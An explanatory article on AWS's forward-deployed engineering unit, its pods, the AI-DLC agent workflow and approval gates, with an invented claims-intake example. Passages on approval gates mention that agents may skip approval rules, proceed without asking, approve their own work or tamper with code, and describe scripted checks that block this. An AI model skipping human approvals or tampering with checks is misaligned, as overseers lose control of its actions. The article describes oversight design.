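# How AWS's forward-deployed engineering teams pair engineers with supervised AI agents

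## What did AWS set up in June 2026, and what problem was it meant to solve?

AWS Forward Deployed Engineering (AWS FDE) is a business unit of Amazon Web Services (AWS) that sends small teams of software engineers to work inside a customer's company, build AI systems there, and then leave. AWS announced the unit on 30 June 2026 with a commitment of $1 billion. The engineers supervise AI agents that do much of the building, and much of what the teams build is more AI agents.

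AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* reports that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and held 28% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, ahead of Microsoft with 20% and Google with 15%. AWS now also sells AI, including agents that recruit staff, write code and process claims, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

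An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans a task of several steps and carries it out using tools. It can query a database, run a program, read the result and choose what to do next. For example, an agent can issue a refund, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. Businesses want agents because they can take actions like this, which is also why businesses hesitate to connect them to live systems.

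A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works for a vendor but is placed inside a customer's organisation to write production code, meaning code for real use in the business rather than for a pilot or demonstration. Bensinger, who reported the launch for Reuters, writes that these engineers also "navigate internal politics". In a job advertisement carried by abilityLinks, AWS expects them to design, build, deploy and run systems alongside the customer's own engineers, and to answer for the outcome.

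The role comes from Palantir Technologies, an American data-software company. Fourth Age's *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates the job title to two decades ago. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave its solutions and integration engineers, a low-status group at most software firms, a grander title and the nickname "Deltas", after the US Army's Delta Force. Palantir's engineers spent months at a time inside government agencies and large companies, building systems next to the staff who would use them, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit to compete with OpenAI*. Much of Palantir's software ran on customers' own machines, and a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes keeping those installations running as the first duty of the job. By September 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Google,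 OpenAI and Anthropic were all advertising for forward-deployed engineers, according to Fortune (2026).

### From pilot to production

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle small claims for damaged cars. Two engineers could build a convincing demonstration fairly quickly. They export a few hundred old claims to a folder, connect a language model, and show the managers that it mostly reaches the same decisions as the human claims handlers did. Everybody is impressed, but the agent is not in use a year later.

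The demonstration used exported data, but a working agent needs the live policy records, repair estimates and fraud warnings, which may sit in three systems that define an "open" claim differently. Before the agent can read any of them, the security team has to decide whether customers' names and bank details may go to a language model, and how much money the agent may pay out without approval. The agent's decisions then have to reach the payments system, and the claims handlers have to see them on the screens they already use. Somebody also has to pay for the agent, answer for it when it pays the wrong person, and change it when the policy wording changes, and the two engineers have probably gone back to their other work by then.

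Real buyers describe much the same obstacles. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed corporate buyers for NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that designs protocols for networks of AI agents. One buyer complained that "most vendors don't get how our approvals or data flows work". Another would not risk client data mixing with someone else's model, whatever the vendor promised. AWS's diagnosis is similar. Brian Mitchell, a product director at AWS, argued in Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) that the hard part is integration, governance and operations, not the model. Francessca Vasquez, the AWS vice president who leads the new unit, told Channel Dive that pilots fail when nobody has linked them to a real business workflow, and that security and governance have to be there from the start.

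AWS sells a solution to the problem it describes, so its account alone is not enough evidence. Its rivals have at least invested on the same assumption. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* lists deployment ventures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud within a few months of AWS's, and notes that none of that money went into a better model.

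### The 95% figure

*The GenAI Divide* reported that 95% of corporate pilots of generative AI had no measurable business impact, a statistic usually cited with this argument. Channel Dive placed it beside its interview with Vasquez. The statistic became famous through *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), an article in *Fortune* on 18 August 2025. Three days later, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) described the statistic's part in a fall in technology shares.

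From January to June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. (Kahn gives 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, which does not match the report's own description of its method.) The researchers reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool made for a specific business task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. They counted an implementation as successful if users or executives credited the tool with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and they measured financial returns six months after the pilot.

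The 95% figure counts every organisation outside that 5% as a failure, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts only the organisations that ran a pilot and finds that 5 out of 20, or a quarter, succeeded. Challapally and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for general-purpose chatbots, where they get about 83%, but not for custom tools. They also define the 5% inconsistently. In one place it is the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", in another it is the share of custom tools that reach production, and the executive summary says 95% of organisations are "getting zero return". Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted at length in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025), read the document several times and still could not find where the 95% came from.

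The sample is also tiny. Wiblin thinks the 5% probably comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three companies. A standard 95% confidence interval for three out of 52 runs from about 2% to 16%, and it assumes a random sample, which this was not. The bar for success was also high, since projects that broke even or were going to pay off in their second year counted as failures. Wiblin points out that the pilots used 2024 models, so the figure is a poor guide to what companies can do with the far stronger models of late 2026.

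The report was written by people who work on agent frameworks, and it concludes that companies need agent frameworks, including NANDA's. Kahn saw no indication that they had skewed the results, but the finding most flattering to a vendor like AWS still deserves some caution. Tools built with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, against about 33% for tools built in-house. The report warns that firms that choose partners may differ in other ways from firms that don't. Both rates are also hard to reconcile with a success rate of 5%, or even 25%, unless "deployment" is a much lower bar than "success".

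Other surveys give different numbers. Kahn cites Capgemini, a consulting firm, which found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production, and S&P Global, which found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, reports that Wharton (2025) surveyed about 800 senior decision makers in the United States in mid-2025, and that three quarters of enterprises in the study reported a positive return. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 54% of respondents at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, though McKinsey also says that most organisations have yet to see significant results. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the same company could count as a success in one survey and a failure in another. Plenty of pilots do stall, so AWS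 is addressing a real problem, but nobody has measured the size of that problem well, and the 95% figure is not a sound baseline for judging AWS.

### What AWS announced

Vasquez, vice president of Frontier AI Engineering and Services, launched the unit during an AWS conference in Washington. She described it to Channel Dive as "a separate business unit within AWS, not a standalone company", unlike the deployment companies that OpenAI and Anthropic founded with outside investors. Mitchell called it an extension of AWS's core engineering. A pod of five or six engineers works with each customer in cycles of about 45 days.

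In its announcement, Amazon claims three differences from the way others do this work:

- **Agents throughout.** AI agents take part in every phase of a project "while human engineers verify and guide". AWS calls the method the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle (AI-DLC).
- **Days in place of months.** AWS says the agents shorten a deployment from months to days, and that each project makes the customer's next one faster.
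- **Self-sufficient customers.** The customer's engineers begin as observers, go on to build alongside the pod, and finish by running the systems without it.

All three were still promises on the day of the announcement. The nearest thing to evidence in it is a statement from Gary Brantley, chief information officer of the National Football League, that the league got new products into production "in just weeks". That is fast, but it is slower than days. Vasquez told Bensinger that AWS would judge the unit by how quickly customers develop a new product or learn new skills. A customer could do both quickly and still have a system that saves no money, so this test is much easier to pass than the one Challapally and colleagues applied to corporate pilots.

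AWS is folding an older team into AWS FDE, the Generative AI Innovation Center, which has built AI systems with customers since 2023. Taimur Rashid, a managing director under Vasquez, told CRN that "we've already been doing this for the past three years". By Vasquez's account, the centre grew out of a machine learning laboratory that AWS set up in 2017 to work with customers. Amazon credits the centre's engineers with work on thousands of customer solutions, including one that helped the ride-hailing company Lyft resolve drivers' support issues 87% faster.

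In The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026), Vasquez mainly describes a change in structure. AWS already had the capabilities but had never put everybody "together in one business unit with a common rubric of deployment". Rashid adds that engineers who built AWS's own production services now work with its scientists on customers' problems. The agent-first method is also new, and is the more interesting change. An old result such as Lyft's is therefore some evidence about the people but little about the method. Even the first named customers were already working with AWS engineers on launch day, so their projects must have begun before the unit was announced.

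Constellation Research left open whether these engineers will be forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) in Palantir's sense, people who understand the customer's business as well as the technology. Its chief executive, Ray Wang, complains of "fake FDEs", who are sales staff with a new title. He says a real FDE feeds what the customer needs back into the vendor's product.

### Delivery agents and customer agents

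Amazon's announcement says that the unit "uses agentic AI to build agentic solutions". That phrase covers both the agents that the engineers use as tools and the agents that they build, and press accounts often fail to distinguish them. Channel Dive, for instance, describes engineers "paired with the agents" that the pod builds.

Delivery agents help the pod plan, write, test and deploy a system. The pod also builds customer agents, which keep running in the business afterwards. At the invented insurer, a delivery agent might read the documentation of the old claims database, draft the code that connects to it, and write tests for that code, with an engineer checking each piece. The customer agent would open a new claim, look up the policy, compare the repair estimate with the photographs and propose a payment.

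AWS has documented a delivery agent elsewhere in the company, the ProServe Delivery Agent, which was built by its consulting arm, AWS Professional Services. According to AWS's *Built from the inside out*, the aim was to free consultants from documentation, status reports and repetitive groundwork. AWS also offers its consulting partners what Pinapala, in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*, calls a "reusable delivery harness", a set of tools that partners can reuse from project to project to build agents.

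CIO Dive gives the clearest account of the other kind of agent. The pod first works inside the customer's company, and the goal is for agents to keep running there long after the pod leaves. CIO Dive also reports that agents will "stay on" to help the customer's engineers continue by themselves, so some delivery agents may remain too.

If a delivery agent writes a faulty connector, an engineer or a test may catch it before any policyholder notices. But a customer agent may misread a claim after the pod has left, which could lead the insurer to pay someone the wrong amount.

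## Who is in a team, and how does an engagement run?

Each pod of five or six engineers works for one customer at a time. Amazon says the pod works alongside that customer's business, engineering and security teams. At the invented insurer, the business team would be the claims managers, who know which odd-looking claims are fine. The engineering team looks after the claims database and the payments system, and the security team sets the agent's limits. The pod needs all three teams early because any of them can stop the project.

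### Five or six engineers, or five or six pods?

Bensinger gave a different size in Reuters, writing that AWS aimed to send "five to six pods of engineers" to customers for 45 days at a time, which could mean thirty or more people inside one company. Most other outlets, including CIO Dive and Channel Dive, which each interviewed Vasquez, put five or six engineers in a pod. The Next Web adds that a pod works inside a single customer at a time, and Quartz reports that each client hosts one pod.

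AWS's hiring fits the majority version, in which each pod has five or six people. A job advertisement for London, Amazon's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager, AWS Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026), describes a manager who leads several pods across several customers, with 15 to 30 or more engineers in total. At five or six people each, that makes about three to six pods, or roughly one per customer. If every customer had five or six pods, even pods of three would occupy all the manager's engineers with one or two customers, so Bensinger probably reversed the phrase.

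The size of a pod can vary somewhat. AWS put the staff of a more junior manager, who leads "a pod", at 5 to 15 engineers on one or more engagements. Fifteen engineers are presumably three pods, but the wording could also mean a single larger team. Some customers will also want a pod that mixes AWS engineers with a partner's.

### What AWS hires the engineers to do

The job is software engineering with a lot of customer contact. At the FDE II grade, AWS wants an engineer who can take one part of a project from gathering requirements to running the result in production. Much of the code connects components, such as a retrieval pipeline that finds relevant records and passes them to the model. The engineer also sets up monitoring and guardrails (limits on what the agent may do), reviews colleagues' code, and finds the cause when something breaks.

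A more senior engineer designs the system as a whole. AWS expects this person to cope when "neither the business problem nor technology approach is fully defined", and to set the standard a system must meet before it goes live. The London advertisement mentions scientists as well as engineers. So a plausible pod would have one senior engineer, three or four engineers at FDE II level and perhaps a scientist, though none of these advertisements gives a standard line-up.

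As described, these jobs pass Ray Wang's test for a real FDE because the engineers write production code and AWS wants them to feed what they learn back into its own services. Amazon specifies that the London post is not a consulting manager's job.

The teams seem weaker in their knowledge of the customer's business. Goldstuck (2026), in *Embedded AI engineers are here*, argues that an FDE has to understand how the customer's operation works, where it may use its data, and which decisions still need a person's approval. The London advertisement asks for ten years of software development and five of managing engineers, but not for experience in any particular industry. Mitchell told Constellation Research that the unit would have such knowledge and that AWS was still working through the details. He also expects partners to supply some of it. If a pod working for an insurer has no insurance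 specialist, it has to learn the business from the insurer within a few weeks.

The engineers may also spend less time on site than "embedded" suggests. AWS asks for 30–50% travel. An engineer who worked every day at a customer's office in another city would travel much more than that, so either AWS mostly picks people who live near the customer or much of the work is remote. The same job requires US citizenship and an active top-secret clearance with a polygraph.

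### From workflow to launch

An engagement starts with choosing what to automate, and AWS wants to automate a whole business workflow. Vasquez told Channel Dive that the unit is "maniacally focused" on end-to-end workflows, and that proving an agent can automate a task differs from building a system a regulated business can operate. At the insurer, reading repair estimates is one task in a workflow that runs from the policyholder's first call, through a fraud check and an approval, to the payment. An agent that reads estimates in seconds saves little time if the claim then waits nine days for approval. But automating the whole workflow requires access to every system involved and consent from every department that owns part of it.

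According to Constellation Research, the pod then works backwards from the customer's problem. The insurer might want to pay small claims within two days without making more mistakes than it does now. The pod asks which decisions would have to happen faster, what data each decision needs, and who has to approve it. Sometimes the insurer should just raise the approval limit, and the pod should find that out before it builds anything.

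AWS attaches a timetable called AI 45 to these steps. In June, Constellation Research described it as 45 minutes to an idea, 45 hours to a prototype, and 45 days for an engagement. In August, after an AWS event in Johannesburg, the Nigerian business publication Marketing Edge described the middle step differently. In its account, the 45 hours are for a feasibility check, which tests whether the customer's data, systems and security are good enough and whether the idea would pay for itself. The 45-day sprint begins only after that check.

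Both descriptions could be accurate, since trying to build a prototype on live data is a good way to discover that the data are unusable. But a prototype that runs on exported claims would impress everybody and prove little, like the two engineers' demonstration. A feasibility check is worth more because it can end in a "no". Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’*, quotes Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the AWS partner BizCloud Experts, who thinks AWS wants rapid prototyping so that teams can "fail fast" and then reach a solution that scales. Noorizadeh used to work at AWS and expects to win business from the new unit, but he does describe a process in which some ideas get dropped.

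The pod's engineers and their delivery agents then spend most of the 45 days building. They use the AI-DLC method to connect the live systems and to write and test the customer agents. At the insurer, they reconcile how three databases define an "open" claim and check the customer agent's proposed payments against those of experienced handlers.

The customer has to agree that the system is safe before it launches. In a job advertisement for a security manager on abilityLinks, AWS describes a typical day that includes a call with a customer's head of information security, who wants assurance about data isolation before approving the system for production. If that person isn't satisfied, the launch can be late even when the pod finishes its code on time.

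After launch, the customer's engineers take over the running system and its documentation. Mitchell told Constellation Research that the customer will have an exit strategy. AWS also expects its engineers to stay and take on further use cases, so for many customers one project may lead to another.

### What the 45 days cover

People at AWS and the outlets covering it use the 45-day figure in slightly different ways. Constellation Research gives it as the length of an engagement. Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive quoted by Marketing Edge, uses it for the time spent "getting into production" after a 45-minute conversation. Vasquez used the word "sprints" with CIO Dive, which suggests that a long project could take several. The period is about six and a half weeks if these are calendar days, or nine weeks if they are working days.

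When the clock starts matters just as much, because if it starts after the feasibility check, a project that fails the check never counts as late. Customers may also have made some slow decisions before AWS arrives. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, quotes Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology, another AWS partner, who thinks the schedule is possible because customers at that stage have already decided where the system will run and which model it will use. In a large company, those two decisions alone could take longer than 45 days.

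AWS never promised a fixed length for engagements. Constellation Research reported at the launch that the time would vary with the use case. By late November 2026, Julia Chen, who runs AWS's core partner organisation, expected engagements by AWS and its partners to reach production in 45 to 90 days, she told Haranas. So 45 days had become the short end of a range, though the headline of her interview still gave it as the time to production.

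### Observers, co-builders, operators

While the pod builds, the customer's engineers also learn to work without it. Amazon calls the three stages observer, co-builder and autonomous operator. Goldstuck gives the same order, but neither source explains what the engineers do at each stage. Any description of that is therefore partly guesswork, though much of it can be inferred from the work itself.

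Observing is an active role. Suppose two of the insurer's engineers sit with the pod while it designs the claims agent. They can tell the pod that a field in the old database changed its meaning some years ago, which nobody in the pod knows. They also have to watch how the pod's engineers check the delivery agents' work, because they will soon do it themselves.

As co-builders, the insurer's engineers write parts of the system. One of them might write the rule that sends any claim above a set amount to a human handler, and an AWS engineer would review it. Later they should swap, so that the insurer's engineer reviews the pod's code. This takes enough working time that an engineer who still spends four days a week on another project will remain an observer, even if the plan lists them as a co-builder.

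An operator has to be able to handle problems without help from AWS. If the agent starts approving twice as many claims, the operator has to work out whether the model, the data or the fraud warnings are at fault, and decide whether to switch the agent off in the meantime. A sensible test would be for the pod to stand back for a week or two while the insurer's engineers run the live system, perhaps with a failure or two planted by the pod. Amazon's announcement doesn't mention such a test.

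The timetable makes this last stage difficult. If the system reaches production on day 45, the customer's engineers can't practise operating it live before then. Either the pod stays past day 45 or the engineers learn to run the system after the pod has gone. The Next Web reported that AWS wants to hand back a self-sufficient team "within weeks", which leaves very little time to both launch the system and practise running it.

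The job advertisements put less emphasis on training the customer's staff than the announcement does. AWS asks an FDE II to train "new team members" and coach "others" through code review, and asks a senior engineer to help junior FDEs become independent. "Others" may well include the customer's engineers, who work beside the pod every day. But AWS is more explicit that engineers should look for opportunities to expand the customer's use of AI. An engineer short of time might reasonably conclude that finding the next project matters more than teaching the customer's staff to work independently.

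### Why so few people?

One argument for a small team is that people need time to keep each other informed. In a team of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, counting each pair once. A team of six has 15 links (6 × 5 / 2) and a team of thirty has 435 (30 × 29 / 2), which is 29 times as many links for five times as many people.

This overstates the case somewhat, because a sensible manager would split thirty people into smaller teams. Five teams of six, with one lead each, would have 75 links inside the teams and 10 among the leads, or 85 in total. The pod's figure of 15 is too low, because it leaves out the customer. If six of the insurer's staff work closely with the six engineers, there are 66 links, 36 of them between the two companies. Those 36 are probably slower, since the two groups have different managers and different names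 for the same things. But adding six more AWS engineers would double their number to 72.

Keeping a team small only helps if it can do enough work, and the delivery agents help it do so. The example closest to a pod's size is from inside Amazon. According to *How agentic AI is rewiring Amazon’s teams and upending its traditions* (2026), six engineers rebuilt the inference engine of Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, in 76 days. The inference engine runs the models and returns their answers. Amazon had expected the job to take 30 developers 12 to 18 months, or 24 to 36 times as much labour as the six engineers used.

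That result is impressive, but nobody ran the thirty-person project it is compared with, so that project's length is only an estimate. The six engineers also took longer than 45 days, even though they were working on their own company's software and didn't have to learn a customer's database or persuade a customer's security team, which is much of what a pod does.

Small teams are faster but have less specialist cover. Building the claims agent requires knowledge of old databases, language model testing, payments, security and the claims handlers' screens. Six engineers can cover those subjects, but mostly with one person on each and nobody to check that person's judgement. AWS partly addresses this by sharing specialists between pods. In the advertisement on abilityLinks, the security manager hears about a guardrail failure in one pod and rearranges the security review schedule to fit in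 a new financial customer. A pod that needs a review that week may have to wait, which would be a problem on a 45-day schedule.

Illness and resignations also affect a small team more. A pod of six that loses one engineer loses about 17% of its people, against 3% for a team of thirty. It may also lose everything it knew about one part of the system, because each engineer owns a whole strand of the work. Code review helps, since at least one colleague will have read the code. A replacement still has to learn the customer's systems, and for the post that requires a top-secret clearance, AWS can't send just anyone who is free. If the engineer who understands the claims database is away for two weeks, they miss almost a third of a 45-day cycle.

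### The physical AI team

The shortage of specialists is probably worse when the system includes a machine. AWS FDE has a team for physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other equipment. *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI* (Stevens, 2026) reports on an interview with the team's head, Alla Simoneau, at an AWS conference in December 2026. (The outlet's video studio is a paid media partner of the conference, though it says sponsors have no editorial control.) Simoneau said the data, models and hardware all have to work together, so the team needs people who understand machines as well as software.

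The team works with both start-ups and large companies. It joins the customer's science and engineering staff, whereas an ordinary pod might spend more time with claims managers. Simoneau called the team "an extended bench" for those staff. Once the two groups agree that the problem is suitable, they work on it together for about 45 days, by Simoneau's estimate. A small model on the device makes the decisions that can't wait, such as when a robot arm should stop. Unusual cases go to the cloud, where the engineers use them to retrain the model.

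Simoneau didn't give the size of the team, and said the goal of the 45 days was to move the solution safely and securely "into something that can move into the real world". That sounds like a machine ready for deployment, a more modest goal than one already working in a customer's factory.

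## What do the agents do, and what do the engineers do?

In AI-DLC, AWS's method for building software with agents, the agents draft the requirements, designs, code and tests. The engineers decide what the system should do, answer the agents' questions, correct the drafts and approve them.

AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle*, by Raja SP, describes a method that Raja SP's team created. In AI-DLC, the AI starts the work by drafting a plan and asking about anything unclear, and it carries out the plan only after people have approved it. The team repeats this loop for every task, from listing requirements to deploying the code. The paper presents AI-DLC as an answer to two approaches that had disappointed AWS. Some companies give programmers an AI assistant but keep all the old meetings and planning documents, while others ask AI to build a whole application by itself.

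### Inception, construction, operations

A project begins with an intent, a short statement of what the business wants. In the inception phase, the AI breaks the intent into units, self-contained pieces of work that each deliver something useful. According to Workshop Studio's *AI-DLC Core Framework*, a copy of AWS's training material, each unit should end the phase with a definition, requirements such as speed and security, a list of risks, and a way to measure whether it serves the intent. The AI drafts these, and the whole team goes through them in a session called Mob Elaboration. The session includes a product owner, who represents the needs of the business. In a pod's project, the product owner would presumably come from the customer, since an AWS engineer can't decide which car claims an insurer should pay.

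In the construction phase, the AI turns each unit into working software. It first models the business logic without reference to any technology. For an insurer, this means defining what a claim is and what can happen to it. The AI then picks cloud services that meet the speed and security requirements, and writes the code and tests. Developers check the output at each step and answer the AI's technical and architectural questions in another group session, called Mob Construction. The phase ends with a tested package containing the code, its settings, and files that describe the servers it needs.

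AWS uses the term "bolt" for one cycle of building and checking. A bolt lasts hours or days and replaces the sprint, the cycle of a few weeks that many software teams use. The "45-day sprints" Vasquez described to CIO Dive are much longer than bolts, and a pod could fit dozens of bolts into one engagement.

In the operations phase, the AI deploys the software and checks its logs and performance measurements for signs of trouble. If it finds any, it consults the runbook (the written instructions for operating the system) and proposes an action, such as adding servers. A developer has to approve the action before the AI carries it out.

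The AI saves the plans, requirements and designs from every phase as files in the project's repository, the shared store where a team keeps its code. A language model starts each new session with no memory of the last one, so it needs these files to write code in the fifth week that follows a decision made in the first. The customer's engineers can read them too.

### How the approvals work

AWS has published the workflow as open source, so anyone can read the questions and approvals. AWS's *Building with AI-DLC using Amazon Q Developer* demonstrates them on a toy project, a web version of the river-crossing puzzle with a farmer, a fox, a chicken and some grain. The user types one sentence, and the AI checks whether the folder already contains code, because it would have to work out how an existing system behaves before changing it. It then writes a file of multiple-choice questions, such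 as which version of the puzzle to build and whether to save scores, each with an "Other" option. AWS had to write a rule to make the AI ask, because language models tend to guess what the user wants and proceed without asking.

The AI checks the answers for gaps and contradictions and writes a requirements document. It then proposes which stages to skip, writes a numbered plan for the code, and writes the code. Each time, it waits for the user to approve the work or ask for changes. One file tracks the project's progress and another logs each prompt, answer and decision. A puzzle that fits on one web page shows these steps well, but so little can go wrong that it is a poor test of them.

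In this early version, the rules are text files that the AI reads along with the user's request. A model usually follows them, but it can miss one, including the rule to wait for approval. AWS's *The method, the mind, and the machine*, a guide to version 2.4 of the workflow, describes a stricter design in which ordinary scripts determine the next step. The AI gets one instruction from the scripts, carries it out, and then gets the next. This makes it much harder for the AI to skip an approval, because the scripts now set the order of the work.

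Version 2.4 also divides the work more finely, into 32 stages across five phases. Initialization sets up the project's files, and ideation examines the intent and sets the scope. Inception, construction and operation follow. A one-file bug fix runs only seven of the stages. Eleven specialist agents, including an architect, a developer and a compliance expert, lead or support the work. In most stages, though, the main AI adopts the specialist's role, so most of these agents are more like roles than separate programs.

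When a stage ends, the scripts open a gate, and a person has to approve the result or ask for a revision. If nobody has typed anything since the gate opened, the scripts reject the approval, so the AI can't approve its own work while the engineer is away. An engineer can still type "continue" without reading the result, so AWS overstates the check's effect when it says the check also prevents rubber-stamping.

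AWS's accounts differ on how many gates there are. The guide to version 2.4 puts a gate between each stage and the next, but AWS's *AI-DLC Workflows 2.4 · Blueprint v3*, a short overview of the same version, mentions only gates between phases. A project that uses every stage would need 31 approvals under the first account and 4 under the second. The higher number would rise if the team repeated the construction stages for each unit, and a pod has only five or six engineers to give the approvals.

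Engineers have some help at the gates. After the AI writes a file, automatic checks look for missing sections and certain kinds of code error. Two reviewing agents also challenge the work, one on its architecture and one from the customer's point of view. By default both use Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model than the Claude Opus that does most of the design and building, but a customer can change that in the settings. A later release, AWS Labs' *AI-DLC Workflow v2.7.0*, ties each review to the exact version the reviewer inspected. That should stop anyone from changing the code after the review and releasing it under the old approval.

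A team can also choose to have fewer gates. In autonomous construction, which a person has to switch on, several agents build different units at the same time, each in its own copy of the code. The scripts merge a finished unit only if it passes its checks and shows no sign of tampering. They also block any change to the overall plan, because nobody is there to approve it.

### What is left for the engineers

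The best public description of the engineers' side of the work is *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (2026), by Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI. It covers software teams inside Amazon, but *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption* (Dotson, 2026) describes the FDE unit as a way of sending such "frontier teams" to customers, so the pods probably work similarly.

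Some of Amazon's teams report writing only 1–2% of their code by hand. Much of the time they save goes into preparation. Engineers write steering files, which give the agents the team's conventions, its coding standards and directions for finding things. They also reorganise old code so that an AI can follow it. The team that rebuilt Bedrock's inference engine put all its code and documentation in one repository and kept the agents' code comments as a form of memory.

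This preparation is slow. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, a senior engineer spent three weeks breaking a project into well-defined tasks before six engineers began a ten-day build. A pod that prepared for three weeks would use almost half of a 45-day engagement before it built anything. It might need less time if it brings good steering files from earlier projects, or more time because, unlike the Prime Video engineer, it would be new to the customer's code.

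AWS wants engineers to "feed" agents rather than "babysit" them. An engineer keeps a queue of clearly described tasks, sets several agents to work at once, and reviews the results when time allows. One principal engineer finished a complete change this way with only a couple of uninterrupted hours, because the agent kept working while the engineer was in meetings. The agents also run the tests and fix failures before anybody looks at the code, so reviewers can concentrate on the architecture and how the parts connect, and leave naming and style to automatic tools.

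This is different from Mob Construction, where the whole team sits together and answers one AI's questions in real time. A group session makes sense for deciding which claims an agent may pay, because the claims manager, the security team and the engineers each know something the others don't. It would waste six people's time if the task were writing a database connector. AWS hasn't published how its pods divide their days between the two ways of working.

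When agents can work for hours by themselves, the bottleneck shifts from writing code to reviewing it and making decisions, Clare Liguori of AWS says in the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (2026). Liguori adds that engineers have to maintain the instructions they give agents, by removing material as well as adding it. An outdated steering file could be worse than none, since the agents will follow it.

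AWS now teaches these skills to its partners, and says it trains them to the same standard as its own FDE teams. *AWS’ $1B FDE Push* (Haranas, 2026) describes three sets of credentials, which engineers earn through practical tests rather than multiple-choice exams. "Ground" covers a company's data and business context, "Orchestrate" covers building dependable agents and recovering from failures, and "Prove" covers testing, security and human control. The list includes little ordinary programming, presumably because AWS assumes engineers already know it.

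### An invented example: claims intake

Suppose the pod at the invented insurer starts with claims intake, which begins when a policyholder reports a crash and ends when a handler can assess the claim. Staff currently copy details from phone calls, emails and a web form into the claims database, and check that the policy covered the car. The claims manager states the intent, which is to open a complete claim within ten minutes of a written report, with no more mistakes than staff make now. The pod will build a customer agent, called the intake agent, to do this. The steps follow AI-DLC, but every detail and figure is made up.

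A delivery agent reads the old database's code and documentation and then asks the team questions. One question is what should happen when a report has no policy number. The options are to reject the report, search by the car's registration, pass the report to a member of staff, or do something else. The claims manager chooses the search, but wants a person to check whenever it finds two policies. The delivery agent drafts 24 requirements from the team's answers. Requirement 11 is that the intake agent opens a claim only if the policy is active.

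An AWS engineer could easily approve that, but the claims manager sees the mistake. Coverage depends on whether the policy was active on the day of the accident. A driver who crashes on 3 March, cancels the policy on 10 March and reports the crash on 14 March is still covered, but the intake agent would turn that driver away. The engineer then finds that the database's status field shows only a policy's current status. Past statuses are in a separate table, which the delivery agent hasn't used.

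The engineer asks for a change at the gate. The delivery agent corrects requirement 11, switches the design to the other table, and adds the driver from March as a test case. The claims manager approves the new requirement and the engineer approves the design. Version 2.4 of the workflow can also turn a correction into a lasting rule, so when the pod automates the payments, the delivery agent should check the accident date without being told.

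Next the delivery agent proposes a nine-step plan for the code. In step six, the intake agent would write new claims straight into the database. The engineer rejects that step because the insurer's existing software checks every new claim for fraud warnings, and a direct write would bypass the check. In the revised plan, the intake agent submits claims through that software, as the staff do. The delivery agent writes the code, runs the tests and fixes what fails, and the engineer reviews the result two days later.

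Before the release, the pod runs the intake agent for a week on copies of incoming reports while the staff carry on as usual. The agent and the staff produce the same claim for 372 of the 400 reports. The claims manager reviews the other 28 with an engineer and finds that the staff were wrong in 9 and the agent in 19. In 17 of those 19, a garage had emailed on a customer's behalf and the agent mistook the garage for the policyholder. The pod adds a rule that sends emails from garages to a member of staff, which leaves the agent with 2 mistakes in 400 reports, compared with 9 for the staff.

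The head of information security checks which records the intake agent can read, and approves the release. The insurer switches the agent on for the web form first and for email a week later. One morning the following month, the share of reports the agent passes to staff jumps from 8% to 30%. A delivery agent reads the logs, finds that somebody has renamed a field on the web form, and proposes a one-line fix. One of the insurer's own engineers approves the fix.

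The delivery agent's code could have passed all its tests and still turned away the driver from March, because both the code and the tests would have come from the same wrong requirement. Catching that error took someone who knew insurance, which is a good reason to have the claims manager present.

### Which tools has AWS named?

Amazon's launch announcement says that pods work with "purpose-built agents" and use "agentic deployment technology", but it doesn't name the products. The best clue is the ProServe Delivery Agent, which Vasquez described on AWS's machine learning blog less than three weeks earlier. A supervising agent passes work to specialised agents for requirements, architecture, coding, security review, testing and deployment. It makes low-stakes decisions on its own and leaves priorities and high-stakes decisions to people. AWS says its consultants put AI-DLC into practice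 this way.

Vasquez led the consulting arm when she wrote that post and now leads the FDE unit. Amazon also promises that both will cut months to days. The pods may well use the Delivery Agent or something developed from it, but AWS hasn't said so.

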